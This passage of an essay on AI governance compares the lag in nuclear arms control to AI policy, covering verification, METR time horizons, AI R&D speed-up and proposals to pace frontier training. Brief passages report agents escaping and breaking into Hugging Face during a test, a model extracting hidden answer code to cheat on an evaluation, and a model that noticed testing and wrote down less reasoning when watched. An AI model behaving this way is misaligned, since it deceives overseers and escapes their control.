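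Copying might still bring forward an agreement between the two leading countries, because a country that can copy or steal its rival's models should catch up sooner. The Soviet Union would not accept nuclear limits that preserved an American monopoly. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. But by the time the trailing country catches up in AI, other countries and private groups may have copies too, and the two leaders could no longer settle the matter between themselves.

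The lack of an event like Hiroshima should slow the public response to AI. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Panda and LaRoche doubt that the agents' escapes in 2026 will produce lasting political pressure, because the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, rather than to a nuclear attack. If AI's harms do build up gradually, people may never all recognize the danger at the same time.

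Hiroshima hastened an American law, but it also hastened Stalin's bomb program, and the first treaty came 18 years later, so it sped up diplomacy less than people often assume. Gene splicing got its rules without a disaster. A visible catastrophe would probably hasten national AI laws, but it might just as easily make rivals race harder.

Existing institutions and experts should shorten the wait, at least for ideas. In 1945 nobody had worked out a theory of nuclear deterrence or inspected another country's missiles. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students met for two days to apply data on past treaties to AI. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure the intensity of verification, came out of that meeting. In March, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published another expert group's findings on what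 the nuclear age could teach people working on AI. Schelling's ideas now reach newspaper readers too. Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses Schelling's account of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline to explain why an AI race could end in disaster that neither side wants.

Strategists can also lose time by borrowing ideas, as American cyber strategists did with nuclear deterrence until 2018. The same could happen with AI institutions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an agency modeled on the US nuclear power regulator. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a model. A familiar model gives negotiators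 a starting point, but they may spend years discovering which parts do not work. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* adds that governments built the nonproliferation system from what they could agree on, which was not always what would have worked best.

Verification is the difference most likely to delay an agreement between rivals. Kissinger and Allison observe that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing. Much of what matters about an AI system can't be seen from outside. Mauricio Baker of Stanford, who examined how verification worked in three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), is more hopeful. According to Hatz's summary, Baker concludes that checking an AI agreement may become no harder than the nuclear checks that succeeded, provided governments focus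 on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Cryptography might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes methods that would let a country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to a rival that it had done so correctly, while revealing only the result. The proof would cover only the computers the country had declared, so the rival would still need a way to find hidden ones.

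Panda wants this technical work to start before an agreement looks likely. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon tell AI researchers that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. They also warn against confusing two kinds of checks. The IAEA looks inside a country for signs that civilian nuclear material is going into weapons, whereas in arms control two governments check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. A company's data center might need both kinds of checks.

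Even when politics is the main obstacle, it is worth doing the technical work first, because political openings can be short. The test ban negotiators of 1963 could use such an opening because experts had already done the groundwork. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect, after a long argument over how to measure them. Relations had improved greatly under Gorbachev, so the scientists do not deserve all the credit, but the politicians had a tested method to use.

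Nobody knows how many years any of these differences would add or remove, so a forecaster cannot simply adjust the 18-year figure. The evidence supports a looser prediction that, relative to agreements, strategic ideas will arrive earlier for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Even that depends on the kind of agreement, because a limit on training needs inspectors, unlike a crisis hotline.

### A history without a nuclear war

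People study every nuclear lag knowing how the history turned out. The 18 years before the 1963 test ban look like a period of learning because the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could easily have led to one.

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Panda and LaRoche list several ways the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in nuclear war. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Panda and LaRoche also cite the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who consider Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba a badly planned gamble that needed extraordinary luck to succeed.

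The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year after 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the 81st power, or about 44 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be about 19 percent. The real risk rose and fell, but 81 years without nuclear war could have come from either a very safe system or a dangerous one with fairly ordinary luck.

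Kissinger and Allison give more credit to skill, particularly American leadership. A near miss can be evidence of restraint, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Kissinger and Allison are also right that governments learned from close calls and installed hotlines and coded locks, but many of these safeguards came after that crisis, so they cannot explain why the world survived it. As Hatz notes, researchers have only one nuclear age to study and cannot rerun it with different decisions.

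People living through the wait for nuclear governance could not tell how it would end. In 1963, the year of the test ban, Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. He had better information than almost anyone, yet he was far too pessimistic, and even now only nine countries have them. But a more optimistic forecast made in September 1962 would have come close to being disastrously wrong a month later, during the Cuban missile crisis.

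A lag therefore measures how long governments took, but not how long they could safely have taken. If the submarine had fired its torpedo and a nuclear war had followed, Schelling's book and the draft test ban of August 1962 would still have existed, but they would have come too late to prevent the war.

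## What happens when the technology moves faster than institutions

Calendar years are a fair way to compare lags only if the technologies change at similar speeds. Taking three years to write a law matters much more if the technology goes through several generations in that time than if it barely changes. Some researchers expect AI to make most technologies change faster, including AI itself.

### A century of progress in ten years

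MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have taken 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real decisions, wrote that if they had been forced to choose within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

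MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human thought, elections and legislative calendars would not speed up along with technology. If human thought did, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare technology outpacing thought to a century of normal technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual speed, a four-year presidential term would span 40 years' worth of technical change. The European Union's AI Act, which took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, would have spanned 32 years' worth.

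The 31-hour figure is more an illustration than a prediction. The missile crisis took as long as it did because of ships, letters and arguments among advisers, and faster research would not speed up most of those. But it would shorten the time between one weapon and the next. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb a little over seven years after its first atomic bomb. At ten times the speed, the gap would be less than nine months, which is shorter than the roughly two years RAND spent on its study of the bomber bases.

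MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a decade like this because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models has grown about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. This hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. But suppose AI one day contributes as much as all human researchers combined, and call each contribution one unit. A year later, humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown about thirteenfold.

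That calculation holds only if AI reaches parity with human researchers and the growth continues afterward. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the trends to slow as training runs reach limits on power and chips. Extra research effort must also produce proportionately faster progress, which is the most doubtful assumption because many experiments take a fixed amount of time. If AI did 80 percent of a project a hundred times faster and the other 20 percent took as long as before, the whole project would go only 4.8 times faster. For the project to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

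AI research is an early test because so much of it happens on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development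 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated the help, or other parts of the work may have held them back. The newest model may also have arrived too recently to affect the results. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), a Russian summary on the technology site iXBT, gives the company's estimate that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on a capability index since August 2025. That is about 17 percent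 faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates since late 2024. Neither company is close to a tenfold acceleration, though METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further gains over the next year.

### Counting the wait in doublings

METR also produces the most widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits the curve to the logarithm of the time, so a model that completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 10 percent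 of 16-hour tasks would have a 50 percent horizon of about four hours.

The horizon, meaning the longest task a model can do half the time, doubles about every three to four months, according to recent estimates. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year delay and grows 64-fold. The table applies the same arithmetic to several historical delays and shows how much smaller the growth would be if each doubling took eight months.

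| Wait | Historical example | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | RAND's study of bomber bases | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | Gene splicing to official guidelines | 512-fold | 23-fold |
| 8 years | Kaufmann's essay to SIOP-63 | 17 million-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 15 years | First atomic test to Schelling's book | 35 trillion-fold | 6 million-fold |

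The trend can sensibly be extended for two or three years at most, not to the bottom of the table. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length doubled every four months, it would be well over a working year after two years. After fifteen years and 45 doublings, a single task would take one person about 700 billion years, which nobody could define or time. The trend will have to slow, or the unit will lose its meaning, long before then.

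People often misread METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take humans. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a computer can score most of them. The human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an employee would.

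The figures are also uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the upper limit of its ability. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

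The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can therefore estimate with some confidence how many doublings will happen during a two-year delay, but can be much less confident about what a model will be able to do at the end of it. Being able to complete tasks 64 times as long also doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous or useful.

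### When an idea goes out of date

Delay does the most damage when a technology changes fundamentally while an institution is still adopting an idea about it. For example, an air force that took ten years to adopt RAND's plan for flying its bombers away on radar warning would have been ready for a bomber attack when the threat had become missiles.

Brodie's principle that the retaliatory force must survive an attack lasted much longer because it applied whatever weapon the attacker used, but it gave officers little idea of what to build. AI strategists face the same choice between a lasting principle and specific guidance. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction specifies what governments should threaten, but it assumes that companies train their best models in large, visible data centers and that AI would take months or longer to improve itself decisively. If either assumption fails before governments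 adopt the theory, the theory will need rewriting. A broad principle, such as keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, would still apply if both failed, but it leaves most practical questions open.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This argument is somewhat convenient for Anthropic, which did not pause. Governments could also have used a pause to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires a dangerous model to study.

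### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument against this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people are especially cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think institutions will have time to adapt.

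METR's latest results partly support them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

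*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He draws partly on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On METR's tasks, the best models have about the same success rate on work that would take a person a full working week, more than ten times as long. The comparison is rough, because METR's human testers start without context and OpenAI's researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

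Adoption inside OpenAI, however, has been fast. The typical researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. OpenAI makes these tools, understands them and needs no regulator's permission to use them. The company has reorganized much of its research within a year but has not automated it, since people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

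Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about hospitals, schools and banks, where slow adoption gives governments time to write rules. Their argument is less reassuring about AI companies, where a model can do harm before it has any customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Amodei thinks a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to seize computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. That may be too pessimistic, but such an attack would not require anyone to adopt the technology first.

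### Using AI to speed up governments

One way to close the gap is to make institutions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments and researchers to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that officials already trust and use them by the time they have to make decisions quickly. They also want to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for civil servants to use advanced AI.

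How much AI could speed up strategy and governance depends on what caused the delays in the past. AI might have greatly shortened RAND's two-year study of the bomber bases, which was mostly calculation. It might also have helped the test ban negotiators tell explosions from earthquakes, but it could have saved them little time on drafting, since the final text took less than two weeks. Faster analysis would not have settled the disagreement over concrete shelters, because the Air Force did not reject them for lack of analysis.

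Evidence on AI research suggests that current models would be better at some government tasks than others. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents answered technical questions successfully 72 percent of the time. Current models might do well at comparing treaty drafts or searching satellite photographs, where someone can check the answer. Choosing which risks to accept is closer to the judgment tasks on which METR found models weak.

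Using AI to verify an agreement is also difficult because the AI must itself be trustworthy. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. An inspector using such a model would have to inspect the model too. A government would probably also have to buy the model from one of the companies it regulates.

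### Slowing the technology

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down. In 2026 this idea gained support inside AI companies. Employees wrote a letter in July, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. He argued that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not want to stop training. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to improve companies' internal controls, make models' behavior safer, learn to see what happens inside them, and test them better. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

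The companies' own delays have been much shorter than a year. OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") adds that companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing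 flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Some critics think these delays are far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates their effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and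 Naam thinks this kind of forecast runs too fast. If Naam is right, the delays would still be small, but automation would arrive later even without them.

Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement during the pause. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Their disagreement depends partly on how long the safety research will take, which neither can know. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) shares Lifland's impatience. He supposes, for argument's sake, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six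 waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, even if no work continued with the older models.

Other objections concern whether a company would slow down at all. Rodriguez points out that rivals can win a company's customers and researchers every week it waits, so even companies that all want a slower pace will hesitate to go first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed training and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. It also acknowledges that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay was probably real, but outsiders still cannot measure it. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants the law to require, could help them do so.

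Slowing down also has a downside for people waiting for what AI might produce. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, takes this seriously but argues that progress would still seem fast. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, cutting that pace in half would only return the company to its speed of a year earlier.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is short compared with the nuclear lags, but some institutions have done useful work in that time. Official guidelines for gene splicing came just under two years after biologists paused the riskiest experiments, though the biologists were not racing a foreign rival. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which did involve rival countries, is a closer parallel to AI. It ended without a treaty after nearly three years.
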